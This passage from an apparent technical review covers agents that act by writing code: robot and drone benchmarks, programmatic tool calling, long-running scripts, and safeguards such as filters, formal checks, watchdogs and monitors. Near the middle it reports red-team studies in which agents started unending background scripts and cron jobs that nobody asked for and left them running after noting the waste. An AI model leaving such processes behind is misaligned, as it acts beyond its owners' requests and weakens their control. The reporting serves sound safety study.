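In one of the successes, Astra won a badminton match 11–4 against an opponent that chose its shots with a trained network. Astra wrote a program that found the shuttlecock with two cameras, fitted a model of air resistance to its flight and swung the racket. The program ran on its own during rallies because there was no time for a model call. Whenever play paused, Astra read the program's logs and revised the code.

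In another task, the robot catches a ball in a cup, tips the ball into a slot, catches it again when it comes back off a ramp, and empties the cup into a moving cart. Seven of the eight agents failed at the second catch in both the Standard and Realtime settings. Opus reported that the ball could be caught only about 1.3 to 1.6 seconds after leaving the cup, and that straightening the cup after pouring already took about 1.4 seconds. The agent has to find a better movement, since a faster program would hardly help. Three agents found one in the Privileged setting, where they could practise.

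Wang and colleagues changed the interface for Astra to test how much practice and exact information help. One change let the agent ask for the exact position, size and speed of every object. The other gave it unlimited resets and let it save the simulator's state and return to it later. These controlled runs covered 391 tasks, 50 of them in real time. The "no success signal" run kept the normal interface but didn't tell the agent when it had succeeded.

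| What Astra could use | All 391 tasks | The 50 Realtime tests |
|---|---|---|
| Normal interface | 28% | 30% |
| Normal interface, no success signal | 31% | 26% |
| Exact state | 45% | 38% |
| Unlimited resets and saved states | 53% | 64% |
| Both | 68% | 80% |
| Privileged setting, same tasks | 77% | 84% |

Across all tasks, exact state raised success from 28% to 45%, resets raised it to 53%, and the two together raised it to 68%. On the Realtime tests, exact state alone raised the number of successes only from 15 to 19, and the run without the success signal suggests that a difference of a few tests can arise by chance. Resets alone raised the number to 32. With both, Astra solved 40 of the 50 tests while the clock kept running, nearly as many as in the Privileged setting. So once the agent had practised and knew where everything was, the delay of a model call didn't usually prevent it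 from solving these tasks.

Resets help an agent learn, but unlimited resets also let it keep trying until something works once, because the grader looks at the last episode and, in most groups of tasks, the first success ends the episode. Of the tasks that Astra solved with resets, it solved only 14% at the first try, and in 66% the winning episode began from a saved state. A program that catches one ball in ten would probably pass under these rules. The scores show that Astra can find a solution, but a builder would still have to run the finished program on new throws to learn how reliable it is.

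Practice through resets helped at precise steps, but exact state alone hardly did. Wang and colleagues looked at 91 of Astra's failures at precise steps, such as inserting a part, following a path or catching a moving object. The run with exact state solved 21%, hardly more than the 19% solved by the run without the success signal, which serves as a rough second attempt. The run with resets solved 36%. Both changes helped more at coarser steps, such as putting an object in a container. Exact state solved 34% of 97 such failures and resets 44%, compared with 14% for the rough second attempt.

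Exact positions may not be enough for a precise movement. In one task, a humanoid robot has to head a ball ten times in a row, with five resets in the Standard setting. Opus first watched two throws while the robot stood still. It then tracked the ball with a camera, calculated its flight, and timed a crouch and push of the legs to meet it. From the third episode on, the robot always made the first header, and Opus used the remaining resets to adjust the waist and ankles so that the ball went back straight. The robot made four headers in the graded episode, compared with all ten in the Privileged setting. Even an agent that knows the ball's position to the millimetre has to work out how far to turn the waist, and the five resets in the Standard setting were not enough for that.

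### A soccer match that needed a trained policy

In the exam's soccer match, the agent controls two humanoid robots against a team controlled by a trained network. It has to command each joint, so the robots can't walk until it has made a walking controller. Wang and colleagues ran two versions of the match with the same opponent and starting scene. One provided a graphics processor (GPU), a reinforcement learning library, copies of the match to train in, and an example in the instructions, while the other provided only ordinary processors (CPUs).

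| Setting and version | Attempts | Trained a policy | Scored a goal | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, GPU | 12 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Standard, CPU only | 12 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Realtime, GPU | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Realtime, CPU only | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four wins in these settings came from trained policies. Astra played in the Standard setting both with and without the GPU. With the GPU, it trained networks for walking and ball control, added tactics in ordinary code and won 10–8. Its robots walked 690 m, almost exactly as far as the opponent's. Without the GPU, it wrote a walking controller by hand and tuned it with search algorithms. The robots fell 59 times, and the match ended early at 3–13.

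The two versions differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the processor, the library, the training copies or the example. The missing part does seem to have been the ability to walk. In the Privileged setting, agents won five matches, three without a GPU, and all five winners reused the opponent's walking network, which came with the simulator.

Other tests also show written code struggling to control two-legged robots. Berman and colleagues had models write Python controllers for simulated robots. The best controllers kept a four-legged robot balanced for the nearly two seconds of the test, but no model got a humanoid to stand up from the ground. On simpler tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models did better with written code than with a policy they had trained themselves, because training adds choices about rewards and settings that can go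 wrong. Code works well when a few measurements determine the right action, but walking on two legs requires dozens of joints to respond together, which favours a network trained over millions of steps. Code and networks can also be combined, as in Astra's winning team, where networks moved the legs and a program determined where to go.

### Fetching a ball with a robot dog

Many commercial robots come with a walking controller, so a program only has to set the speed and direction. In an August 2025 experiment, two teams of Anthropic employees, one with Claude's help and one without, had to program a robot dog of this kind to fetch a beach ball. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude told its robot to walk at 1 m/s for five seconds when the other team's table was less than 5 m away. The organiser grabbed the robot in time. A program that checked the distance ahead as the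 robot walked could have stopped it automatically.

In June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher connected a laptop to the robot, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands and its move from one task to the next. Opus finished five tasks alone:

- connecting to the robot's camera
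- connecting to its lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances
- writing a program that lets a person steer the robot
- tracking the robot's path
- detecting the beach ball

Over three trials, Opus took an average of 12 minutes and 7 seconds for the five tasks, compared with 264 minutes for the human team with Claude in 2025. Opus wrote 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth as many as that team.

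Only the last task, fetching the ball without a person steering, required code that moves the robot in response to a moving ball. The detector has to find the ball in new images, but it doesn't move the robot. Opus failed at the fetching task. Its code got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball toward the starting point, but didn't control it well enough to bring it back. People had done this with a hand-held controller by watching where each push sent the ball and adjusting the next one. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the task can be done with written code. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current Claude models could do it with more time and supporting software.

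A fast program loop may not have helped much here, because the robot can correct the ball's path only when it touches the ball. If a push is 5 degrees off, the ball is 26 cm to one side after 3 m. The program can measure that error twenty times a second, but the robot has to walk around the ball before correcting it. Each push therefore has to be fairly accurate, and the code has to use the result of each push to adjust the next.

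Following a person with a drone is easier in this respect because every new image shows an error that the drone can begin to correct at once. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, the company Andon Labs tested 15 models on the five parts of such a task: building a map of an office from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, detecting the right person and following them. Andon compared the results with those of reference code that its staff had written with the help of coding agents. In its best simulated runs, Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the reference code on every part except building the map, but its average run did so on only three of the five. On a physical drone, its code detected and followed the person better than the reference code did.

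But Fable couldn't complete the whole task, because the drone couldn't get from one room to another. The navigation code has to keep checking the drone's position against the map during the flight, and the map was wrong. In one flight, the drone flew into a wall that Fable had mistaken for a doorway.

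## Code as the action of a software agent

Coding agents also work without a robot, on files, databases and web services. These agents have a program loop and a model loop but no motor loop. In some of them, every action is a script that can call a set of tools. The script's printed output and any error messages go back to the model, as in the multi-turn tests of CaP-X.

The main alternative to code is the single tool call, in which the model outputs a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format, usually JSON (a text format for structured data). *ALRM* compared the two approaches for robots.

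### One task, two ways

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking which of 20 employees have overspent their budgets. If the model makes one call at a time, it requests one employee's expenses, reads them and requests the next. If each list is 2,000 tokens long, the model ends up with 40,000 tokens of expenses in its context. Because it processes the earlier lists again at every step, it reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens in total. Requesting all 20 lists at once avoids the repetition, but the model still has to read 40,000 tokens and add up the amounts.

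With invented function names, a script for the same task might look like this:

```
over = []
for person in get_team("sales"):              # 20 people
    items = get_expenses(person["id"])
    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    if spent > person["limit"]:
        over.append((person["name"], spent))
print(over)                                   # all that the model sees
```

The model writes these lines once and then reads a short list of names, but it never sees the expenses. If `get_expenses` returns only the first 100 items of a longer list, the script adds up those 100 and may miss someone who has overspent. A model reading the raw result might have noticed a field indicating that more pages follow. The script can check for that field only if the model thought to include the check when writing it.

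### CodeAct

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do better when they act by writing code, a method they called CodeAct, than when they make single tool calls. They tested 17 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, all now long out of date.

Their first experiment used API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use, with tasks that needed only one call, so loops and conditions could not help. Each of 17 models wrote calls in Python, in JSON and in a set text format. Python gave the most correct calls for 8 models, JSON for 5 and text for 4. None of the open models did best with JSON, but the newer of two GPT-4 versions did, with 82.7% of calls correct compared with 76.7% in Python. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies had trained their proprietary models to produce JSON calls.

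The second experiment used 82 newly written tasks that usually require several tools, in areas such as web browsing, finance and travel planning. Each model had up to ten turns and no worked examples, and its answer had to match the correct one exactly. The table leaves out six open models that solved no more than four tasks in any format.

| Model | Success, code | Success, JSON | Success, text | Turns, code | Turns, JSON |
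|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74.4% | 52.4% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1% | 56.1% | 45.1% | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% | 39.0% | 29.3% | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 51.2% | 26.8% | 20.7% | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 29.3% | 15.9% | 14.6% | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 22.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% | 31.7% | 24.4% | 8.8 | 8.6 |
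| text-davinci-003 | 20.7% | 18.3% | 7.3% | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Lemur 70B (open) | 13.4% | 15.9% | 12.2% | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Llama 2 70B (open) | 11.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 9.7 | 9.8 |

Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, although that count includes two ties among models that solved almost nothing. The newer GPT-4 solved 61 tasks with code and 44 with text, its next best format. Since the same model wrote single calls more accurately in JSON, its gain probably came from loops, conditions and variables rather than familiarity with Python. The tasks also favoured code because Wang and colleagues designed them to require combinations of tools.

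Two small open models were then trained on 7,139 recorded runs, with preference given to runs in which a model hit an error and corrected it. After training, the model based on Mistral 7B solved 12.2% of the 82 tasks, up from zero, while the one based on Llama 2 still solved none.

### Calling tools from a script

Developers began to offer this approach as a product feature in late 2025. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In *Code Mode*, a September 2025 post by the internet company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai describe software that turns MCP tools into a library of TypeScript functions. The model then has a single tool, which runs the code it writes. Varda and Pai argue that models write code better than tool calls because they have seen code from millions of real projects but only contrived examples of tool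 calls. They give no success rates, and the API-Bank results show that even in 2023, not every model was better at writing code than tool calls.

In Anthropic's version, the script runs in a container, an isolated environment. When the script calls a tool, it pauses while Anthropic's service sends the request to the developer's program. The program returns the result, and the script continues from the same line. Only the script's final output reaches the model. A script can also pass data from one tool to another without the model copying it. In Anthropic's example, an agent attaches the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting to a customer record. If the model made each tool call separately, the transcript would pass through it twice, which could add 50,000 tokens.

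Most of the published measurements come from Anthropic. The last row in the table is a test by the analyst firm AIMultiple.

| Setting | Measured by | Effect of calling tools from scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Project-management agent with 75 tools | Anthropic | About 38% fewer billed input tokens, same accuracy |
| Web research (two benchmarks) | Anthropic | Performance up 11% on average, 24% fewer input tokens |
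| Airline, retail and telecom tasks (τ²-bench) | Anthropic | Same scores, about 8% higher cost |
| Customers' requests with 10 to 49 tools | Anthropic | Typically 20% to 40% fewer tokens |
| Agents using tools through MCP | AIMultiple | 78.5% fewer input tokens, 2.2 times as many output tokens |

CodeAct's main result was higher accuracy, but in two of Anthropic's tests the cost changed and accuracy did not, perhaps because recent models make fewer mistakes in a chain of tool calls. In τ²-bench, the agent makes only one or two calls per turn, one after the other, so a script adds overhead and saves nothing. Anthropic advises against scripts when the model has to reason about each result before making the next call.

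Much larger savings are possible when an agent has access to thousands of functions, because the model no longer needs to read all their descriptions. In *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post, Carey calculates that describing the company's more than 2,500 API endpoints as separate tools would take 1.17 million tokens, more than the largest models could read at once. Cloudflare's server instead provides two tools, whose descriptions take about 1,000 tokens. One runs code that searches the list of endpoints, and the other runs code that calls them.

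In Carey's example, a user asks an agent to protect a website from attacks that flood it with traffic. The agent uses four tool calls to search for the relevant endpoints, look up the allowed settings, list the existing rules and fetch two sets of them. These calls only read information, so the agent would still have to change the settings.

Scripts can't handle every task. In Anthropic's system, a running script can receive only text from its tools and can't call the tools for operating a screen or browser, so an agent working through a graphical interface has to return to the model to choose each action.

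### Scripts that call models

Some steps require a judgment that ordinary code can't make, such as whether a customer's message is a complaint. A script can call a language model for such a step, as the *Code as Policies* programs did through `parse_obj`.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, use this to process inputs too long for a model to read at once. The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session and tells the main model little more than its length and how it begins. The model then writes code that divides the input and calls a model on each part. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) includes a prompt for a system of this kind, with a function called `llm_query_batched` that sends many requests at once. To count the types of question in a long list, a script could use it like this:

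```
lines = context.splitlines()
groups = ["\n".join(lines[i:i+50]) for i in range(0, len(lines), 50)]
replies = llm_query_batched(
    ["Give one type per line for these questions:\n" + g for g in groups])
labels = "\n".join(replies).splitlines()
print(len(lines), len(labels), Counter(labels))
```

A list of 5,000 questions takes 100 model calls, but the main model reads only the totals. Printing both lengths is a simple way to catch a reply that skips a question, which would otherwise make the count wrong without raising an error.

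Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of handling long inputs, with GPT-5 as the main model. In their system, scripts called the cheaper GPT-5-mini. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, had the input in a file. The table gives scores in percent.

| Method | Questions about code | Research in 1,000 documents | Labelling every line | Comparing pairs of lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
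| CodeAct with model calls | 24.0 | 0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive system, no model calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive system, with model calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

Keeping the input out of the model's context and searching it with code was enough on the first two tasks, where OpenCode did slightly better than the recursive system. Model calls helped most when nearly every line of the input mattered, because scripts without them had to guess a question's type from keywords. The CodeAct agent could also call models, but its context had to hold the whole input, which on the research task was far larger than GPT-5's context window.

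The recursive system cost between $0.11 and $0.99 per task on average. When Zhang and colleagues let the called models write scripts and call models of their own, the labelling task cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25, so a few runs must have been very expensive. They leave runaway costs to future work. The extra level of calls lowered the labelling score of Qwen3-Coder, which is weaker at writing code, from 48% to 26%. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops to syntax errors, which now occurred at both levels.

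A script can also call agents, each of which runs its own model loop. In May 2026, Anthropic added "dynamic workflows" to Claude Code, in which the model writes a JavaScript program that starts other agents, collects their results and decides what to run next. Anthropic describes this as moving the plan into code, whereas in its other multi-agent features the model decides turn by turn which agent to start. For example, a workflow can run a checker, start an agent to fix each fault and repeat until the check passes or progress stops.

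The largest published example is a translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, hundreds of agents wrote the files in parallel, with two reviewers for each file, and a loop then kept fixing the code and running the tests. Eleven days after the first commit, the translation had about 750,000 lines of Rust and passed 99.8% of the existing tests. The announcement includes no comparison with agents that a model coordinates turn by turn, so it is unclear how much the script itself contributed. Anthropic warns that workflows use substantially more tokens than an ordinary session.

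### Scripts that keep running

The budget script ends within one turn, and the model reads its output immediately. Other scripts wait for an event while the model is idle. Anthropic's example is a script that monitors a chat channel for a message announcing that a software release is live. If the message takes half an hour to arrive and the script checks every ten seconds, it makes 180 checks without a model call. Like the robot loops, the script needs a time limit in case the release fails.

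Claude Code has a tool called Monitor that runs a script in the background and passes each line of output to the model, so the script determines which events reach the model. The script stops if the session ends, and Anthropic notes that resuming the session doesn't restart it.

A script can also outlive the session that created it, either as a background process or as a job for cron, a standard program that runs commands on a schedule. Suppose a user asks an agent to check an online shop every minute and restart it if it has failed. The agent writes this and leaves it running on the server:

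```
while True:
    if not is_healthy("shop"):      # new reading on every pass
        restart("shop")
    sleep(60)
```

This is a re-sensing program, and it makes about 1,440 decisions a day without another model call. If a model made each decision in ten seconds, they would take four hours a day. Claude Code can also schedule a prompt instead of a script, but then every run calls the model. In an open session, a prompt can run once a minute. For cloud tasks that run without a session, Anthropic's minimum interval was one hour as of April 2026. An hourly check would detect a failure after half an hour on average, compared with half a minute for the script.

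But the script also repeats any mistake 1,440 times a day. If the shop takes 90 seconds to start, the next check comes after 60 seconds, finds it down and restarts it again. The shop then never comes back, and the script is what keeps it down. If the real problem is a full disk, restarting doesn't help. And if an engineer stops the shop for maintenance, the script starts it again within a minute. A safer version waits longer after a restart and knows when to give up:

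```
attempts = 0
while now() < end_date:
    if is_healthy("shop"):
        attempts = 0
    elif attempts < 3:
        restart("shop")
        attempts += 1
        sleep(180)                  # longer than a normal start
    else:
        notify("Shop still down after 3 restarts")
        break
    sleep(60)
```

The script handles the ordinary failure and leaves the rest to a person or a model. But if the shop recovers after each restart and crashes again a few minutes later, the counter returns to zero each time and nobody gets a message. Counting restarts per hour would catch this.

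*Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents a case in which scripts kept running after a routine request. Researchers gave agents access to email, a chat service and a file system, then looked for ways to make them misbehave. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported "Setup Complete!" Both scripts were infinite loops with no stopping condition.

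The researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly answered that they would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version. In another test, two agents had to reply to each other's messages. One set up a cron job that checked for new messages indefinitely, and the exchange went on for at least nine days.

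The researchers designed these requests to cause loops, and a request to monitor a file can reasonably mean monitoring it until further notice. The damage was also small, since the nine-day exchange used about 60,000 tokens. But the owner of the server had not asked for any of these processes. Leftover processes may be common, since *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that agents running Claude and Gemini left some behind in a test.

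An expiry date limits how long a forgotten script can run. Claude Code deletes a session's recurring tasks after seven days for this reason, but a process that an agent starts directly on a server has no expiry date unless someone adds one.

### Exact readings, error messages and undo

A script that reads a bank balance gets the exact number, without the noise of a camera or an object detector. In this respect, software agents work under conditions that robots have only in simulation. But a script can still read the wrong thing. An online shop's status page may show that the server is running while customers can't pay. A reading can also go out of date, because other people and programs use the same systems. If two scripts each read that one item is left in stock, both may sell it.

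Error messages give a software agent feedback that a robot lacks. When a gripper misses a cube, the program often continues as if the grasp had succeeded, whereas a call to a missing file fails at once with the line number and the cause. A script can handle some errors itself and leave the rest to the model. In Anthropic's system, for example, a tool that doesn't respond within about four minutes raises a timeout error inside the running script.

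A timeout only means that no reply arrived. If a payment went through but the confirmation was lost, a script that retries will pay twice, so it should first check whether the payment exists. The shop script has a similar weakness if `is_healthy` treats a failed network connection as a failed shop. The robot in CaP-X failed in the same way when it dropped a cube because the camera couldn't see it.

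Some mistakes made by an agent's code are easy to undo, while others are impossible to undo. Version control can restore a file, and a database can cancel a group of changes before they become final. Cloudflare creates a new sandbox for every script in a few milliseconds and discards it afterwards. This removes only the changes made inside the sandbox, so it can't undo an email that the script sent through a tool.

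Automatic retries are risky when the first attempt has already done part of the work. When an agent in a Claude Code workflow stalls, a new attempt starts from the same prompt with no record of the first. Anthropic notes that any files the first attempt changed stay changed. If the task was to raise a spending limit by $100, the second attempt may raise it again. An instruction to set the limit to $600 gives the same result no matter how many times the agent follows it.

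## Checking a generated program and limiting what it does

A database can cancel a bad change, but a robot that has broken a glass can't put it back together. Someone has to judge a generated program before it moves anything, and the robot needs limits that still hold if that judgement is wrong. Builders commonly use six safeguards, each with gaps:

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
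|---|---|---|
| Banned calls and imports | Code that deletes files or opens network connections | Permitted calls with dangerous values |
| Tests in simulation | Crashes and frequent failures | Rare situations and errors in the simulator |
| Formal checks | Violations of a stated rule, for any reading | Rules nobody stated, and facts the checker has wrong |
| Limits on speed, force and time | Long, fast or violent movements, whatever the cause | Small, gentle mistakes |
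| Monitors during the run | Broken conditions, sometimes before harm occurs | Conditions nobody wrote down, and objects out of view |
| A stop that works mid-task | Anything that a person or monitor notices in time | Faster accidents, and harm that stopping itself causes |

### Filters, isolation and tests

A filter for banned calls and imports, like the one in *Code as Policies*, checks only names, so it would accept a command to drive at 5 m/s as readily as one to drive at 0.1 m/s. Python code can also reach the same function in many ways, so a list of permitted functions is safer than a list of banned ones.

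Isolation limits what a program can do if it gets past the filter. When an agent's answer in the Embodied First Exam is a program, Wang and colleagues run it without network access or administrator rights. The program can't read the files of the simulator or the grader, and all its processes end before the grader records a result. These restrictions protect the computer but wouldn't protect a person near a real robot arm.

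Tests in simulation examine the robot's movement, but a program can pass all of them and still be unreliable. A program that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests in a row. A robot that ran it 200 times a day would fail about six times a day.

A test that checks only the final state can also pass a bad run. In one of the exam's tasks, the robot has to tip a tray so that a potato rolls into a box, without touching the potato. GPT-6 Astra's robot brushed the potato with a finger while adjusting its grip on the tray. The potato still ended up in the box, but the attempt failed because the grader checked for contact throughout the run.

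Any edit to a program can break something that used to work. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that keeps an edit only if the edited program passes static checks (which examine the code without running it), a rerun of earlier tests, and the benchmark's own grader.

### Checking code against stated rules

A test tries particular readings, while a formal checker can reason about all of them at once. Suppose a program slows the robot down as it approaches a target:

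```
speed = min(0.5 * distance, 0.1)
robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=speed, z=0)
```

The robot must never exceed 0.1 m/s in either direction. Every test with a positive distance passes. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, would find that a distance of −4 m gives a speed of −2 m/s. A faulty sensor could return such a value and send the robot backwards at that speed. If a lower limit of −0.1 is added to the code, the solver can prove that no reading breaks the rule.

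Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, built a checker of this kind into a system called NeSyRo. (This is a different Ahn from the one who led SayCan.) NeSyRo is designed for robots that lack some of the information they need, such as whether a drawer is locked. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns the instruction into a specification of goals and constraints, then writes a program.
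2. An SMT solver checks the program against the specification. If it finds a conflict, the model revises the program.
3. The system goes through the program's skill calls in order. A planner gives each call a 1 if it can find a plan that includes the skill, given what the robot knows, and a 0 otherwise. A small language model estimates how plausible the call is, and the system multiplies the two scores.
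4. If the product is below a threshold, the model writes a short probe program to get the missing information. The probe goes through the same checks before it runs.
5. The model rewrites the doubtful call using the new observation. Once every call passes, the robot runs the main program.

For example, the plausibility of opening a drawer might be 0.8. If the robot doesn't know whether the drawer is locked, the planner's score is 0, which makes the product 0, and the robot tests the drawer first. If the drawer turns out to be unlocked, the product rises to 0.8 and the call passes.

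The table shows which part of this helped in simulation, giving success rates averaged over four types of task. "Solver check" and "model review" are existing methods that inspect the code but don't send the robot to look for missing information.

| Method | More than half of the key information missing | A little missing | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 18% | 31% | 73% |
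| With a solver check | 23% | 36% | 79% |
| With a model review | 25% | 46% | 85% |
| NeSyRo | 61% | 68% | 86% |

NeSyRo did about as well as a simple review by a language model when the robot had all the information, and much better only when information was missing. In those conditions, logically correct code can still fail because the robot doesn't know, for example, which drawer is locked. The solver check alone added about five points when information was missing, so most of NeSyRo's gain probably came from probing.

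On a real Franka arm with missing information, success rose from 10.6% with Code as Policies to 57.5% with NeSyRo, and irreversible actions fell from 53 to 7. Model review alone reduced irreversible actions to 29 but left the success rate at 10.6%. NeSyRo couldn't help when the plan was right but the arm couldn't carry it out. On tasks that required pressing a light switch, it succeeded 20% of the time, even with complete information, because the arm often missed the switch.

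These experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards. Stronger models wrote better programs but still benefited from the checks. On long simulated tasks with missing information, OpenAI's o3 succeeded 45% of the time without NeSyRo and 75% with it.

This design cannot guarantee everything the word "verified" suggests. The same model writes both the specification and the program, so if it misunderstands the instruction the same way in both, the solver finds no conflict. The planner also relies on predefined descriptions of what each skill needs and does, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the system's use in the real world. The probes run before the main program, so if someone locks a drawer after the probes have run, the system still treats it as unlocked.

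### What no checker can decide

No checker can judge every possible program. Suppose someone had a function, `never_moves`, that could take any program and always say correctly whether it would leave the robot's arm still. A programmer could then write this:

```
def contrary():
    if never_moves(contrary):
        move_arm()
```

If `never_moves` returns true, the arm moves, and if it returns false, the arm stays still. The answer is wrong either way, so no such function can exist. Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to show that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

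This rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that sometimes returns "can't tell". A builder can reject every program that gets this result. To avoid rejecting too many useful programs, the builder can have the model write in a restricted language, with no recursion, no code that generates more code, and a maximum number of passes for every loop. Every program in such a language finishes if every function it calls finishes. A checker can then add up the steps a program would take in the worst case. Linux similarly checks small programs that users load into the core of the operating system, and rejects any that it can't show will finish.

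A useful guarantee that a generated program will stop has to limit its running time as well as the number of loop passes. One program in *Code as Policies* drives a robot until it sees an apple, using a loop, `while not detect_object("apple")`, that has no upper limit. If a builder limits the loop to 60 passes and each takes half a second, it ends within 30 seconds. If the detector slows down and each pass takes two seconds, the same loop can take two minutes. Three nested loops of 1,000 passes each are certain to end, but at a tenth of a second per inner pass they would take about three years.

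### Limits on speed, force and time

The apple program tells the robot to move at 0.1 m/s. If detection fails, the robot never stops, and it could travel 360 m in an hour. With a 30-second limit, it travels at most 3 m:

```
deadline = now() + 30
try:
    while now() < deadline and not detect_object("apple"):
        robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0.1, z=0)
finally:
    robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0, z=0)
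```

The `finally` block sends the stop command even if the detector raises an error. But if the detector hangs, the program never gets back to the time check, and if the computer crashes, the `finally` block never runs. The 3 m limit is reliable only if the robot's own controller also enforces it.

A common solution is a watchdog, a timer in the controller that stops the robot if no new command arrives within, say, one second. If the program crashed in the apple example, the robot would roll another 10 cm before it began braking. The watchdog doesn't help if the program keeps sending bad commands, so the controller also needs its own 30-second limit on the whole movement.

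The controller must limit speed too. When a user asked the robot in *Code as Policies* to go faster, the model doubled the speed to 0.2 m/s. At that speed, the robot could travel 6 m in the same 30 seconds, instead of 3 m. Even a 3 m limit is too long if there is a staircase 2 m away.

A limit can itself cause errors if it changes a command without reporting the change to the program. Suppose a program commands 0.2 m/s for five seconds, then continues as if the robot had moved 1 m. If the controller silently caps the speed at 0.1 m/s, the robot has moved only 0.5 m, and every later step starts from the wrong place. The interface in the Embodied First Exam avoids this by reporting every joint value it reduces to stay within the limits.

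A low force limit protects people and fragile objects but may prevent the robot from pushing a plug into a socket. Even a low limit won't prevent every accident, because a light push can knock a glass off a table.

### Monitors during the run

Unlike fixed limits, which apply to every task, a monitor can check conditions that matter only for the current one. In *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes such monitors as code. For each step of a task, GPT-4o lists conditions that must hold during the movement and conditions that must hold at the end. For example, when a robot carries a lobster to the stove in a pan, the pan must stay level during the movement and be above the stove at the end.

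A segmentation model finds the relevant parts of the objects in images from two cameras, and the system reduces them to a few 3D points. GPT-4o then writes a function that checks the conditions using the positions of these points. With invented names and an invented distance limit, it might look like this:

```
def monitor(pan, lobster):
    if angle(surface_normal(pan), UP) > 15:       # degrees
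        return False, "The pan is tilting"
    if distance(centre(pan), lobster) > 0.20:     # metres
        return False, "The lobster has left the pan"
    return True, ""
```

A tracking program updates the points as the robot moves. If the function returns false, the robot stops immediately, and GPT-4o uses the stated reason to plan the next step. The tilt check can prevent an accident, and the distance check detects one after it has happened. GPT-4o writes the function once per step, so neither check needs another model call while the robot is moving.

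Zhou and colleagues compared this method with DoReMi, which repeatedly uses a vision-language model to check from the current image whether something has gone wrong. They used the same robot control policies with both methods.

| Task | No monitor | DoReMi | Code-as-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks, 30% chance of a drop at each step (simulated) | 22% | 77% | 88% |
| Stack blocks, placement off by up to 3 cm (simulated) | 15% | 40% | 63% |
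| Sweep half of the blocks into an area (simulated) | 0% | 17% | 75% |
| Pour tea, with and without disturbances (simulated) | 18% | 0% | 40% |
| Pick up an object that someone then takes away (real robot) | 0% | 69% | 93% |

The monitor in effect turned open-loop grasping into closed-loop control. A bad monitor can be worse than none. In the tea task, the robot succeeded in 7 of 40 runs without a monitor. With DoReMi, it never succeeded, because the model misjudged the teapot's tilt from single images. Code-as-Monitor calculated the angle and raised the number of successes to 16.

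Zhou and colleagues measured how often the robot completed its task, but not how often the monitor missed a problem or raised a false alarm, so their results don't show how reliably it would prevent injuries. The monitor also depends on what the cameras can see. In a task that involved shelving a book, using one camera instead of two reduced average success from 65% to 40%.

Monitors also need a way to report uncertainty. Gao and colleagues describe a system with five verdicts: pass, fail, insufficient evidence, blocked and safety stop. The CaP-X program that dropped its cube had only two verdicts, so it classified a hidden cube as a failed grasp. With an "insufficient evidence" verdict, it could have looked again before acting.

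### A stop that works mid-task

A reliable stop button has to signal the robot's controller directly, without going through the generated program. The simplest way to add a stop button is to have the program check a flag on every pass through its loop, but the program can't check the flag while it waits for a primitive to return. If the primitive takes ten seconds, the robot can keep moving for up to ten seconds after someone presses the button. If the program hangs, the button doesn't work at all.

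Ending the program may not stop the robot either. After a position command, the robot goes to that position and stops, but after a velocity command, as in the apple program, it may keep driving. The agent may also have started other processes that can still send commands. When time runs out in the Embodied First Exam, the software first ends every process in the agent's workspace, and then the simulator refuses any request that would cause more movement. If the order were reversed, a leftover process could interfere while the simulator was recording the result.

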